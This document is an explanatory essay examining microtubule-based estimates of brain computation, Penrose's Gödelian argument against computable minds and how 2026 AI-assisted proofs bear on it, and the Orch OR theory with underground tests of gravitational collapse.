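The factor of 10^8 appears to be a mistake. With the same formula, spacing and Debye length, the interaction energy of two single charges on neighbouring tails is about a thousandth of the thermal energy. Two upright tails have 100 such pairs of charges, which together come to nearly a tenth of the thermal energy. This is too weak for one tail to determine what the next one does, but it isn't negligible, and it grows as tails lean towards each other. The calculation is therefore good evidence against reliable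 switching from tail to tail, but it doesn't rule out a slight influence.

Tuszynski's group had reached a more favourable conclusion two years earlier. Priel, Tuszynski and Woolf (2005), in *Transitions in Microtubule C-termini Conformations as a Possible Dendritic Signaling Phenomenon*, found that a tail has two fairly stable positions, upright and attached to the surface, separated by a barrier of about six times the thermal energy. In their simulations, tails were fully or partly attached about 15 percent of the time. They also proposed that signals could travel without tails pushing each other, through MAP2, a protein that links neighbouring microtubules and attracts positive ions along its length. When a nearby tail drops, it disturbs the ions at one end of the protein, and in the simulation the disturbance travelled along it at about 2,000 metres per second.

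The paper predates Georgiev and Glazebrook's calculation, so it isn't a reply to it. The simulated wave also depends on some doubtful assumptions. Nobody knew MAP2's three-dimensional structure, so the researchers modelled the ions as a straight chain joined by springs. They also gave the ions very little drag. Judging by how fast sodium diffuses in water, a free sodium ion meets more than a thousand times as much drag as they assumed. With that much drag, the disturbance would fade as it spread instead of travelling as a wave.

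In a talk abstract, *The possibility of neuronal information processing via electrodynamic signaling*, Tuszynski describes a working hypothesis that such waves affect the ion channels in a neuron's dendrites. If so, the waves could change when the neuron fires, and microtubule signals would then meet the second condition for an operation. This signalling would be entirely classical.

Georgiev and Glazebrook prefer a different explanation, in which the electric currents of an active neuron move many tails at once. The tails would then respond to information, but they would add little to an estimate of brain compute, because they would all follow an electrical signal that changes over milliseconds and that detailed neuron models already include.

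### What microtubules do in neurons

Microtubules are important to synapses and memory, mainly because of what they transport. Motor proteins such as kinesin walk along them carrying receptors and the RNA instructions for making proteins near synapses. Priel and colleagues cite an experiment on slices of the hippocampus, which is needed for memory, in which blocking the motor proteins weakened the response of synapses. They also cite research on mice that lack part of MAP2, which have abnormal hippocampal neurons and altered memory for the setting of an event. Removing the tubulin tails cuts the rate at which kinesin moves cargo to about a quarter of normal. Microtubules also hold various enzymes in place.

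Transport is slow compared with thought. Kinesin travels at roughly one micron per second, so a delivery takes nearly two minutes to cover 100 microns of dendrite and more than 11 days to reach the end of a one-metre axon. The changes in shape that depend on such deliveries are slower still. Sandberg and Bostrom report that the small outgrowths on which many synapses sit can change over hours or days, and whole branches over months. A person can recognise a face or answer a question long before a new delivery could matter, though learning may depend on such deliveries.

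Transport also involves far fewer events than the highest estimates assume. Kinesin uses one ATP molecule per step, so even if the brain used all its energy for transport, it could power only about 2×10^20 steps per second. Synapses respond to the cargo that arrives, regardless of how many steps it took.

Hameroff (2022), in *Consciousness, Cognition and the Neuronal Cytoskeleton*, argues that microtubules also store memories. When a synapse is active, calcium enters the cell and activates the enzyme CaMKII, which he says can attach phosphate groups to as many as six tubulins at once. The resulting pattern would be a lasting record of the signal. He also cites tau, a protein that binds to particular places on a microtubule and directs motor proteins to where their cargo is needed.

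Storage of this kind would make tubulin relevant to behaviour but would not require a high estimate of brain compute. Carlsmith estimates that the brain's synapses pass on 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. If each signal changed six tubulins, the total would be at most 6×10^15 changes per second, which is within his ordinary range. Hameroff reaches 10^27 only by assuming that all tubulins also switch ten million times per second.

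### When a model can leave out the tubulins

Whether a model has to follow each switch depends on scale separation, the insensitivity of large-scale behaviour to fine detail. In Sandberg and Bostrom's example, a laser's light comes from a huge number of atoms interacting with an electromagnetic field, but a simulation can use a few large-scale quantities to predict how the beam grows and fades, without following each atom.

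Kinesin takes about 100 steps per second. If a tubulin tail moves a billion times per second, it moves about ten million times during each step, and kinesin can respond only to the proportion of time that the tail spends up or down. A model can store that proportion as one number and update it 1,000 times per second, which is fast enough to follow the neuron's voltage. This reduces Tuszynski's 10^28 changes per second to 10^22 updates per second. Nearby tails exposed to the same voltage can share a number. With one number for each of the 10^16 compartments that Sandberg and Bostrom use in their protein simulations, the total is 10^19 updates per second, one billionth of Tuszynski's figure.

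The simplification fails if single movements set off larger changes before the movements average out. As a rough guide, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest ignoring energy differences smaller than the thermal energy, about 4×10^-21 joules. They make exceptions for parts of the cell that are isolated from their surroundings and for events too fast for heat to spread. The tails aren't isolated, since they stick out into salt water. Hameroff's quantum proposal relies on the first exception, because he places the important events in oily regions inside the tubulin, away from the water.

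### Why the brain would need so many neurons

Sandberg and Bostrom also object to Tuszynski's figure on the grounds that if neurons had so much computing power inside them, a large brain would seem unnecessary, especially as neurons use a lot of energy. Divided among 10^10 neurons, Tuszynski's 10^28 operations per second comes to 10^18 for each neuron, ten times the top of Carlsmith's range for the whole brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Even if each had only a hundredth of the capacity that Tuszynski's figure gives a human neuron, the worm would perform 3×10^18 operations per second, also more than Carlsmith thinks a human brain is likely to need. Other cells contain microtubules too, so the same reasoning would imply that the liver has a great deal of computing power.

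Hameroff's work suggests one reply, that single cells can do a great deal. *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, swims and finds food and mates, and he says it also learns, all without synapses. He attributes these abilities to its internal skeleton. Microtubules do move the tiny hairs it swims with, but when it bumps into something and backs away, an electrical signal in its membrane makes the hairs reverse. Its behaviour shows that a cell can process information without synapses, but it isn't evidence that this takes anything like 10^16 operations per second.

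The best reply is that a brain may need many neurons for reasons other than computing power. It has to collect signals from the whole body and control hundreds of muscles, and it may need a great many connections to store what it learns. Even neurons with great computing power could be limited in how much they can communicate. This is possible, but it would make the brain strangely unbalanced between computation and communication. Christiano roughly estimates that a spike carries 10 bits, so on Tuszynski's figure, a neuron that fires once per second would perform 10^17 operations for every bit it sends. Carlsmith mentions a similar objection to the much lower figure of 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The objection is that evolution would have done better to move some of the energy and space from computation to communication.

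## Penrose's argument that human understanding cannot be computed

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose used a theorem of logic that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 to argue that mathematicians can do something no computer program can. If he is right, the brain must use physics that no computer can simulate, so he looked for unusual physics inside neurons.

### Gödel's theorem

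A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements from them, precise enough for a computer to check any proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic fails to prove some true statements about whole numbers. In outline, the proof for a system F runs as follows:

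1. Gödel gave every statement and every proof in F a number. The claim that proof number y proves statement number x then becomes a claim about two whole numbers, which F can check by arithmetic.
2. He constructed a statement G, with number g, which says that no number y is the number of a proof of statement g. In other words, G says of itself that F cannot prove it.
3. Suppose F did prove G. That proof would have a number, and F could check it and so prove that G has a proof. This contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent.
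4. If F is consistent, then, it does not prove G. That is what G says, so G is true.

F can prove the statement "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

Penrose also gives a version of the argument about computer programs. Some computations never stop, such as a search for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers. Suppose program A takes the number of a program and an input, and stops only if that program would run forever on that input. When both numbers are n, what A does depends only on n, so some program, say program k, does the same thing when given n. Running program k on input k is then the same computation as using A to test program k on input k. If that computation stopped, it would have to run forever, which is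 a contradiction. So it runs forever, and A never establishes this, although anyone who knows that A is reliable can.

Penrose uses the term "P-sentence" for a statement that a particular computation never stops. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, can be written as a P-sentence. It is equivalent to the claim that a certain inequality holds for every whole number. A computer can check the numbers in turn, so the hypothesis is true if a search for an exception never stops.

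### The argument step by step

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine is equivalent to a human mind, because a person can see that the machine's Gödel sentence is true and the machine cannot prove it. Penrose's version is about the methods of proof that mathematicians share:

1. Suppose a formal system F captures every P-sentence that human mathematicians could in principle establish.
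2. Mathematicians' methods are sound, and mathematicians know this.
3. Mathematicians could also come to know that F captures their methods.
4. They could therefore know that F is sound, which makes it consistent, and so know that its Gödel sentence is true.
5. F cannot prove its Gödel sentence, which is a P-sentence.
6. Mathematicians could therefore establish a P-sentence that F does not capture, which contradicts the supposition.

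Any program that generates theorems can be rewritten as a formal system, so the argument would apply to every computer.

The argument clearly establishes a narrower claim, that mathematicians are not using an algorithm they could know to be sound. In his reply to nine critics, Penrose (1996) pointed out that none of them disputed this. They disputed the further claim that mathematicians could not be using a sound algorithm without knowing that it is sound. Gödel was more cautious than Penrose. *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, by the logician Feferman, quotes a 1951 lecture in which Gödel concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable, though his theorem does not settle which.

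### Whether we could recognise our own algorithm

The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepts for the sake of argument that human reasoning is sound, but sees no reason to think we could identify the system F behind it. Introspection does not reveal F. Brain scans might, but a person who used them would be drawing on information from outside F, and a system can, without contradiction, learn from an outside source that it is consistent.

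Penrose had suggested that we could recognise F as sound without knowing that it is ours. We would see that its axioms are true, and its rules could not seem dubious to us, because we would be relying on them ourselves. Chalmers replies that this works only if F is written as axioms and rules like those in a logic textbook. F might instead be a simulation of an entire brain that takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes". Logicians can convert such a program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the brain itself, and nobody could see that they are valid just by looking at them. Every step of a written proof can still be obvious, because the process that finds a step can be far more complicated than the step itself.

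Penrose answers that mathematicians are doing what they think they are doing, so their methods ought to be knowable. He also asks where an algorithm too complicated to understand could have come from. It would have to handle questions that the standard axioms of set theory cannot settle, which did not affect our ancestors' survival. If AI researchers produced it instead, they would know the training procedure even if they could not follow the result. He argues that a robot mathematician could then use that procedure to derive a formal system for its own mathematics.

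The point about training is a good one, but the argument still fails because knowing how engineers trained a program does not show that everything it proves is true. The robot would still need to be certain of its own soundness.

Penrose later relied more on evolution. *Can computers become conscious?*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes a 2016 debate at which Penrose suggested dropping the argument from Gödel. Penrose argued that natural selection could not have favoured an algorithm for mathematics, because such an algorithm would not have helped anyone escape a sabre-toothed tiger. Selection must instead have favoured a general capacity for understanding, which he said is not algorithmic. Aaronson replied that claims that something could not have evolved have a poor record in biology. Penrose's claim that this capacity is not algorithmic also needs its own argument, because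 a general capacity to learn could be an algorithm too.

### Whether mathematicians know that they are consistent

Alan Turing considered and dismissed the argument from Gödel's theorem in his paper on machine intelligence. Gödel's theorem limits a machine that never makes mistakes, but people do make mistakes. The logician Gottlob Frege, for example, built a formal system for set theory that turned out to be inconsistent. A machine therefore need not be infallible to count as a person's equal.

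Penrose replies that such errors are correctable. He is interested in what mathematicians could establish in principle, and he thinks that science would collapse if mathematical reasoning were unsound at its foundations. But a mathematician can be right to trust the usual methods without being certain that they will never lead to a contradiction. Aaronson, for example, is very confident that the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent. The standard axioms of set theory also seem consistent to him, but he has no idea whether they remain so when a certain very strong axiom about infinite sets is added. He forms these opinions by trial and error, and Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent a program from doing the same.

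Feferman says that logicians can also gain confidence in a system by proving that it is consistent if some more trustworthy system is. They have done this for many systems, and it doesn't require anyone to see directly that all the axioms are true. Feferman considers a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but says that Penrose's argument does nothing to strengthen that view. He also found technical errors in *Shadows of the Mind*. Penrose acknowledged them, and both agree that they do not affect the main argument.

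*Shadows of the Mind* contains another argument, which Penrose regards as its central new one and which Chalmers thinks most critics missed. It avoids the problem of identifying F, because the mathematician only has to suppose "I am F" and see what follows:

1. If I am F, then F is sound, because I am sound.
2. Let F′ be F with "I am F" added as an axiom. If I am F, then F′ is sound too, because adding a true statement to a sound system leaves it sound.
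3. So if I am F, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. I have reached that sentence by reasoning from "I am F", and F′ is supposed to capture everything I can reach in this way. But F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
5. I am therefore not F, and the same reasoning works for any other system.

Chalmers blames the contradiction on the assumption that I know I am sound, and shows that this assumption causes trouble even for a reasoner that is not a computer. Suppose a reasoner can do arithmetic, knows that it believes its own conclusions, and knows that it can draw ordinary logical inferences. Gödel's method gives a sentence H that means "I do not believe H". The reasoner can work out that believing H would lead it to contradict itself, since it would also believe that it believes H. So if it is consistent, it does not believe H, and H is true. If the reasoner is certain that it is consistent,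 it will conclude that H is true, and will therefore believe H and contradict itself.

Penrose replies that the paradox arises only because Chalmers lets the reasoner judge sentences of every kind. He imagines an oracle that correctly judges every P-sentence and judges no other sentences. It can trust its own judgments without contradiction because H is not a P-sentence, so the oracle never has to judge it.

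This answers Chalmers as far as the oracle is concerned, but the oracle is not a computer. The claim that a formal system is consistent is itself a P-sentence, because it means that a search for a contradiction among the system's proofs will never stop. A consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, even if it deals only with P-sentences. So either mathematicians are not computers, or they do not know for certain that they are consistent. Penrose chooses the first. The second seems much easier to accept, since mathematicians make mistakes and often have to guess whether strong axioms are consistent. Most logicians and philosophers who have studied the argument think it fails, although they disagree about where.

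### What the argument would show, and why it led to physics

If Penrose's argument were sound, no amount of computing speed would be enough to reproduce some human abilities, so the argument would give no figure for brain compute. No program can decide correctly, for every computation, whether it will stop, and running the program faster does not help. This limit applies even to a computer with 10^43 FLOP/s, Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for simulating every molecule in the brain.

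It is less clear that anyone would notice the difference between a person and a program. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a person produces only a finite amount of speech and writing in a lifetime, so some program could produce the same output. Penrose replied that a program that stored answers to every possible question would need an absurd amount of memory, and that its programmer would need to understand mathematics to fill in the right answers. He is right about stored answers, but a program can also work answers out. Gödel's theorem means that no program can settle every P-sentence correctly, but it does not rule out a program that proves every theorem people will ever prove.

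Penrose turned to physics because the known laws seem computable. Aaronson's working assumption is that a computer can simulate them to any desired precision, using random numbers where quantum mechanics gives only probabilities. A brain that obeyed only those laws could not have the uncomputable understanding that Penrose attributes to mathematicians, so he concluded that the known laws are incomplete. He looked for the missing part in the collapse of superpositions, whose outcome is random in the standard theory. Randomness would not explain mathematical insight, so he proposed objective reduction, a collapse caused by gravity whose outcome is neither random nor computable.

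In 1996 Penrose acknowledged that nobody had yet found the full theory. He also said that no experiment could show directly that physics is non-computable. Physicists would have to test the theory in other ways and then infer non-computability from its mathematics, just as they call Newton's physics deterministic because his equations are.

Chalmers thinks readers who reject the argument from Gödel have little reason to accept non-computable physics, or to think that quantum processes are essential to thought. Penrose says he also has strong reasons from outside that argument. Aaronson admires Penrose for being nearly the only AI sceptic to propose a physical property that would make the brain different from every existing computer. But Aaronson sees no evidence that brains can solve non-computable problems, or even efficiently solve the hardest problems that computers can solve only slowly.

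### AI mathematics in 2026

Penrose expected the difference to show in what computers can do. *Shadows of the Mind* includes a dialogue with a robot mathematician, meant to show that the idea of such a robot leads to absurdity. In 1996 he said he did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could converse so easily and intelligently. He also expected that sensitive enough questioning would usually expose a computer that had no genuine understanding.

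On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof is correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independently written checkers had accepted it.

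Two of those checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof if set theory is sound. The mathematicians relied on a proof in another system, much as Feferman describes, and did not claim to see directly that Lean's logic has no flaws.

A defender of Penrose could say that the necessary insight came from Alpöge. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) argues that current AI could not have found the proof without months of expert guidance. An earlier attempt partly supports Marcus. Anthropic reported that Claude failed when asked to resolve the hypothesis,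 although it found a new related result.

The results OpenAI released on October 6 relied less on human guidance. Its models had produced hundreds of results, most of them from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is extremely hard. Lean has also checked a version of this proof. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper horribly written, but said that the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code" built by a strange recursive construction.

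Nobody had a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for the models to copy. The defender might answer that the models still relied on human understanding, because they learned from proofs written by people. Penrose made a similar point about stored answers, which somebody first has to get right. But if computers can use what people have written to find new proofs this difficult, they do not need a non-computable process of their own to do so.

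On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of another conjecture from the 1970s, about the limits of computing with addition and multiplication. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two proofs give different bounds. Success at this level is therefore not limited to one company or to one mathematician's collaboration with a model.

None of these results directly refutes the argument from Gödel. Gödel's theorem never implied that a computer could not prove the Riemann hypothesis. A theorem with a Lean proof is a theorem of a fixed formal system, and a program that listed every possible proof in order would eventually reach it. But such a search would take far too long to be useful, and Feferman called it ridiculous to suppose that mathematicians work that way. He wrote that they use insight and inspiration to find a proof, and only then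 can a machine check it. He agreed with Penrose that finding proofs requires understanding, which machines cannot share. The results of 2026 test that part of Penrose's case.

### Solving problems and understanding them

If Penrose's claim is that solving deep mathematical problems requires non-computable insight, these results are strong evidence against it. The Riemann hypothesis is among the hardest P-sentences that mathematicians have tried to settle, and a computer did a large part of the work. The Unique Games proof is stronger evidence because the model needed less help. There may still be problems that only people can solve, but there is now no sign of which ones they would be, and Gödel's theorem does not identify any.

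The claim might instead be that computers lack conscious understanding, however many theorems they prove. The results cannot refute this, because they show only what the computers produced. Hameroff's view that no amount of computation can explain conscious experience is a claim of this kind, and so is part of Penrose's view. That part predates the new evidence, since Chalmers wrote in 1995 that consciousness was Penrose's ultimate target.

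Many mathematicians also distinguish between solving a problem and understanding it. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows why they might worry. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to write out the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

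The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that something counts as a proof only if it gives people insight. By that definition, nobody has yet proved the Riemann hypothesis, but the computers have still established that it is true. These complaints are about whether people understand the proofs, and people may come to understand them later. The complaints don't support the idea that the brain does something non-computable.

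Limiting Penrose's claim to consciousness protects it from this evidence, but then the claim no longer implies that computers will perform any task worse than people. Penrose wanted it to imply more. He held that a computer cannot properly simulate the brain's physical action, and he distinguished this position from the view that a computer could simulate everything the brain does without being conscious. Someone could agree with Penrose about simulation and still accept that computers may reach the same results by other means. Non-computable physics in the brain would then not prevent an AI system from doing everything people do.

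## How collapsing quantum states are supposed to produce thought

In 1989 Penrose suggested that the brain performs something like a quantum computation ending in a non-computable collapse, but he knew of no brain structure that could carry it out. Hameroff proposed microtubules, which he had been modelling as computers. They set out their combined theory, Orch OR, in *Orchestrated Objective Reduction of Quantum Coherence in Brain Microtubules* (Hameroff and Penrose, 1996). It combines Penrose's idea of the collapse and his gravitational rule for when it happens with the biology Hameroff contributed.

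### From superposition to firing

In their 2014 review, Hameroff and Penrose describe a cycle that runs roughly as follows:

1. Signals from synapses set the states of tubulins in a neuron's dendrites and cell body.
2. Some of the tubulins enter a superposition of two states and influence their neighbours, so that together they act as the qubits of a quantum computer.
3. The superposition spreads through entanglement, a quantum link that gives several objects one joint state. It extends along microtubules and into other neurons, perhaps through gap junctions, which are small channels that join the insides of neighbouring cells.
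4. The superposition grows until it reaches a threshold set by gravity. It then collapses everywhere at once, leaving each tubulin in one definite state.
5. The collapse is a moment of conscious experience. The pattern of tubulin states it leaves behind influences whether and when the neurons fire, and the cycle starts again.

Nobody has shown that the third step happens. Sergi, Messina and colleagues (2025), who want to develop the theory further, acknowledge in *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* that entanglement between neurons is unproven. For the last step, Hameroff and Penrose cite recordings from the cortex of awake animals, in which the voltage that makes a neuron fire varies from one spike to the next. They suggest that microtubules cause the variation. The recordings don't identify the cause, which could be something more ordinary,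 such as the random opening and closing of ion channels.

Hameroff and Penrose think gravitational collapses happen in all matter, and that each one produces a brief experience without any meaning. Usually a superposition becomes entangled with its surroundings before it collapses, and their mass also counts towards the threshold. The surroundings then trigger the collapse and make its outcome random. Collapses in the brain are called "orchestrated" because, in their theory, the superpositions there carry organised information and stay isolated until their own mass brings them to the threshold.

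In the 1996 paper, the orchestration comes mainly from proteins attached to the microtubules, such as MAP2. These proteins keep certain tubulins out of the superposition, as a finger holds one point of a violin string still, and so affect which patterns can form. Later accounts add calcium, synaptic activity and the voltage across the cell membrane. Sergi and colleagues looked for theoretical work on how these slower processes would steer a quantum state and found none.

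### The collapse formula

According to general relativity, mass curves space and time. An object in a superposition of two places should therefore produce a superposition of two slightly different curvatures. Penrose argues that such a state is unstable and estimates its average lifetime with a formula that the physicist Lajos Diósi had reached earlier by another route:

t = ħ/E_G

- t is the average time until the superposition collapses, in seconds.
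- ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05×10^-34 joule-seconds.
- E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass, in joules. For one object in two positions, it is the energy needed to pull two copies of the object apart against their mutual gravity, from the same place to those two positions.

More mass or a wider separation raises E_G and shortens the lifetime. Hameroff's *Quantum computation in brain microtubules?* (1998) estimates that an isolated atom would stay in superposition for a million years, and a one-kilogram cat for 10^-37 seconds. Each t is an average, as in radioactive decay, and individual collapses happen at random, earlier or later than t.

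The formula gives the time of a collapse but not its outcome. In the 1996 paper, each outcome has its standard quantum-mechanical probability, which would make the choice random. Penrose expects a non-computable rule to replace this randomness, but the theory's only equation does not include one.

### How many tubulins a collapse needs

Hameroff and Penrose often use a time of 25 milliseconds, because the brain's electrical activity tends to oscillate at about 40 cycles per second during consciousness. The number of tubulins follows in four steps:

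1. E_G is ħ/t, or 1.05×10^-34 divided by 0.025, which is 4.2×10^-33 joules. That is nearly a trillion times less than the Landauer limit for erasing one bit.
2. Almost all the mass of a tubulin is in its atomic nuclei. The calculation treats its 110,000 protons and neutrons as about 9,000 carbon nuclei.
3. Moving one carbon nucleus by about its own width contributes Gm²/a. Here G is the gravitational constant (6.7×10^-11 in standard units), m is the mass of the nucleus (2×10^-26 kilograms) and a is its radius (2.5×10^-15 metres). The result is about 10^-47 joules.
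4. Reaching 4.2×10^-33 joules takes about 4×10^14 nuclei, or 4×10^10 tubulins.

Hameroff and Penrose give 2×10^10 tubulins. The difference comes from rounding in the 1996 paper and hardly matters in such a rough estimate. They assume that 0.1 percent of the 10^9 tubulins in each neuron take part, so a collapse involves 20,000 neurons.

Hameroff and Penrose point out that neuroscientists have proposed groups of 10,000 to 100,000 neurons as the basis of conscious thought. Their own estimate falls in this range, but that isn't evidence for the theory, because they guessed that 0.1 percent of tubulins take part. If every tubulin took part, 20 neurons would be enough. In 1996 they also arrived at 10,000 neurons from quite different inputs, assuming 10^7 tubulins per neuron, of which 1 percent took part, and a collapse after half a second.

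A faster collapse needs a larger E_G and so more tubulins. The table scales the figure of 2×10^10 tubulins to other collapse times, keeping the 0.1 percent assumption.

| Time to collapse | E_G in joules | Tubulins | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 milliseconds | 2×10^-34 | 10^9 | 1,000 |
| 25 milliseconds | 4×10^-33 | 2×10^10 | 20,000 |
| 10^-7 seconds | 10^-27 | 5×10^15 | 5×10^9 |
| 10^-8 seconds | 10^-26 | 5×10^16 | 5×10^10 |

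Tuszynski and colleagues objected that E_G is too small to affect a protein, since heat supplies far more energy. Hameroff and Penrose reply that E_G is an uncertainty in the energy of the superposition, and that it only sets the superposition's lifetime and exerts no force. This is a fair answer, but it means some other mechanism has to turn the outcome of the collapse into a change in the neuron's firing.

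### From protein shapes to dipoles

In the 1996 version, each tubulin was in a superposition of two shapes, which put its mass in two places about 0.2 nanometres apart. McKemmish and colleagues objected that tubulins could not keep changing shape without using too much energy and producing too much heat. Hameroff and Penrose agreed, and had already moved towards electric dipoles, in which a cloud of electrons shifts to one side or the other of an oily region inside the tubulin. In 2014 they said they now favoured magnetic dipoles, which depend on the direction of the electrons' spin. Either kind of dipole can flip while the protein keeps its shape.

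This answers the objection about heat, but it makes the gravitational threshold harder to reach. Electrons weigh very little, so the collapse still depends on how far the nuclei move. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that shifting an electron by one nanometre moves a nearby carbon nucleus by a few femtometres (millionths of a nanometre), about the width of the nucleus. They say the effect of spin on the nuclei is less clear. The spin version, which they prefer, therefore has no firm collapse time.

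The change also made the theory harder to test. Biologists can look for two shapes of a protein, but a shift of a few femtometres in a living cell is far too small to see. Experimenters can look for electrical or magnetic oscillations in microtubules instead, but finding them would not show that any mass was in superposition.

### From slow collapses to beats

The other large change was in the speed of collapse. Critics doubted that so many tubulins could stay in superposition for 25 milliseconds in a warm cell, where decoherence may be far quicker. Hameroff and Penrose also noted that if 25 milliseconds is only an average, the collapses come at irregular intervals, and it is hard to see how these could produce a steady rhythm of 40 cycles per second.

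A group led by Anirban Bandyopadhyay in Japan had reported electrical oscillations in microtubules at thousands to billions of cycles per second. In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose proposed that superpositions might collapse on a similar timescale, after perhaps 10^-8 seconds. The slower brain waves would then be beats, like the throbbing sound of two notes that are almost in tune. A beat's frequency is the difference between the two frequencies that produce it, so in their example, oscillations at 10,000,000 and 10,000,040 cycles per second produce a beat of 40 cycles per second.

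This eases the problem of decoherence, because a superposition now has to survive for a much shorter time, and it can explain a steady rhythm. But it requires a far larger superposition. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that a collapse after 10^-8 seconds would involve 10^9 neurons, or 1 percent of the brain. By their formula, that is enough only if about 5 percent of the tubulins in those neurons take part, 50 times the share they assumed before. They also say that the superposition should last much longer than one oscillation, but an oscillation at 10 million cycles per second takes 10^-7 seconds, which is longer than the lifetime they suggest. *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes the theory with a lifetime of 10^-7 seconds and 10^15 tubulins, a fifth of the 5×10^15 in the table.

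Beats also make the theory harder to test. In the earlier version, the brain's rhythm depended on how many tubulins were involved, so 80 conscious moments per second needed about twice as many as 40. Now the rhythm depends only on the difference between two frequencies, so measuring it doesn't show how many tubulins take part. The theory also doesn't predict the difference of 40 cycles per second in the example, which Hameroff and Penrose chose to match the brain waves.

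The theory's proponents have also relaxed some of its other predictions. Orch OR works best if tubulins are arranged in a pattern called the A-lattice, but studies of mouse brains mostly found a different one. Hameroff and Penrose replied that the A-lattice may be rare, or may appear briefly in patches. They had also predicted that a gel of the protein actin would shield microtubules from their surroundings, but by 2014 they considered this moot because Bandyopadhyay's group had reported its results without any gel.

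### Searches for radiation from collapse

The most direct test of the formula would be to put a small object in two places at once and see whether its quantum state collapses when the formula predicts. Hameroff and Penrose suggest using a crystal 10 micrometres wide, held in two positions about one nuclear diameter apart for seconds or perhaps minutes. Nobody has yet isolated such an object well enough to do this. Physicists have instead looked for a side effect that some versions of gravitational collapse predict.

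In Diósi's version, collapse comes from random fluctuations that constantly act on all matter. These would make every particle jitter, which the physicist Catalina Curceanu calls a "permanent zigzagging" in Quanta Magazine's *Experiments Spell Doom for Decades-Old Explanation of Quantum Weirdness*. Charged particles give off radiation when they jitter, so ordinary matter should emit very faint X-rays and gamma rays.

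The strength of the predicted radiation depends on R_0, the distance over which the theory spreads out each particle's mass. Some spreading is necessary because E_G would be infinite for a mass concentrated at a point. Halving R_0 makes the radiation eight times as strong. Physicists can treat R_0 as an unknown constant and measure it, or they can follow Penrose and use the actual spread in a nucleus's position, which comes from its quantum and thermal motion. In a cold germanium crystal, this spread is about 5×10^-12 metres.

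Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked for the radiation with a germanium detector at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where the rock overhead blocks nearly all cosmic rays. *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by members of the team, explains the results. In about 62 days the detector recorded 576 events in the relevant energy range, compared with the 506 the team expected from ordinary radioactivity. With Penrose's value of R_0, Diósi's theory predicts roughly 140,000 events. R_0 must be at least 5.4×10^-11 metres, about 11 times Penrose's value, to be consistent with the data.

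In 2022 the Majorana Demonstrator, another germanium detector, raised the minimum for R_0 to about 8.7×10^-11 metres. *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT* (2025) then reported a minimum about five times larger, 4.5×10^-10 metres, using a dark-matter detector filled with liquid xenon. This is wider than a typical atom. Diósi's theory could still be correct if R_0 is larger than this, or if the fluctuations are weaker at high frequencies.

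### What the limits mean for Orch OR

Derakhshani, Diósi and colleagues (2022), in *At the crossroad of the search for spontaneous radiation*, applied the Gran Sasso result to Orch OR and found the theory highly implausible when it relies on the simplest kind of gravitational collapse. If the mass of a nucleus is spread over at least 5.4×10^-11 metres, moving the nucleus by a few femtometres hardly changes where the mass is, so E_G is tiny. McQueen (2023), in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*, reports their result that a collapse after 25 milliseconds would require 4×10^23 tubulins in 4×10^17 neurons, about four million times as many neurons as a brain has.

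McQueen accepts this conclusion but says that nobody had advocated the version of Orch OR it refutes. Penrose shares Diósi's formula for the lifetime of a superposition but rejects his account of how collapse happens. In Penrose's account, a superposition collapses instantly, without constant jitter. He adds that the collapse is retroactive, so that afterwards the particle has always been close to where it ended up. The particle therefore never receives a sudden push and gives off no radiation. Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi, agree that the radiation searches did not test Penrose's formula. *Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational self-energy* (2025) describes another theory of gravitational collapse, without random fluctuations, that also predicts no radiation.

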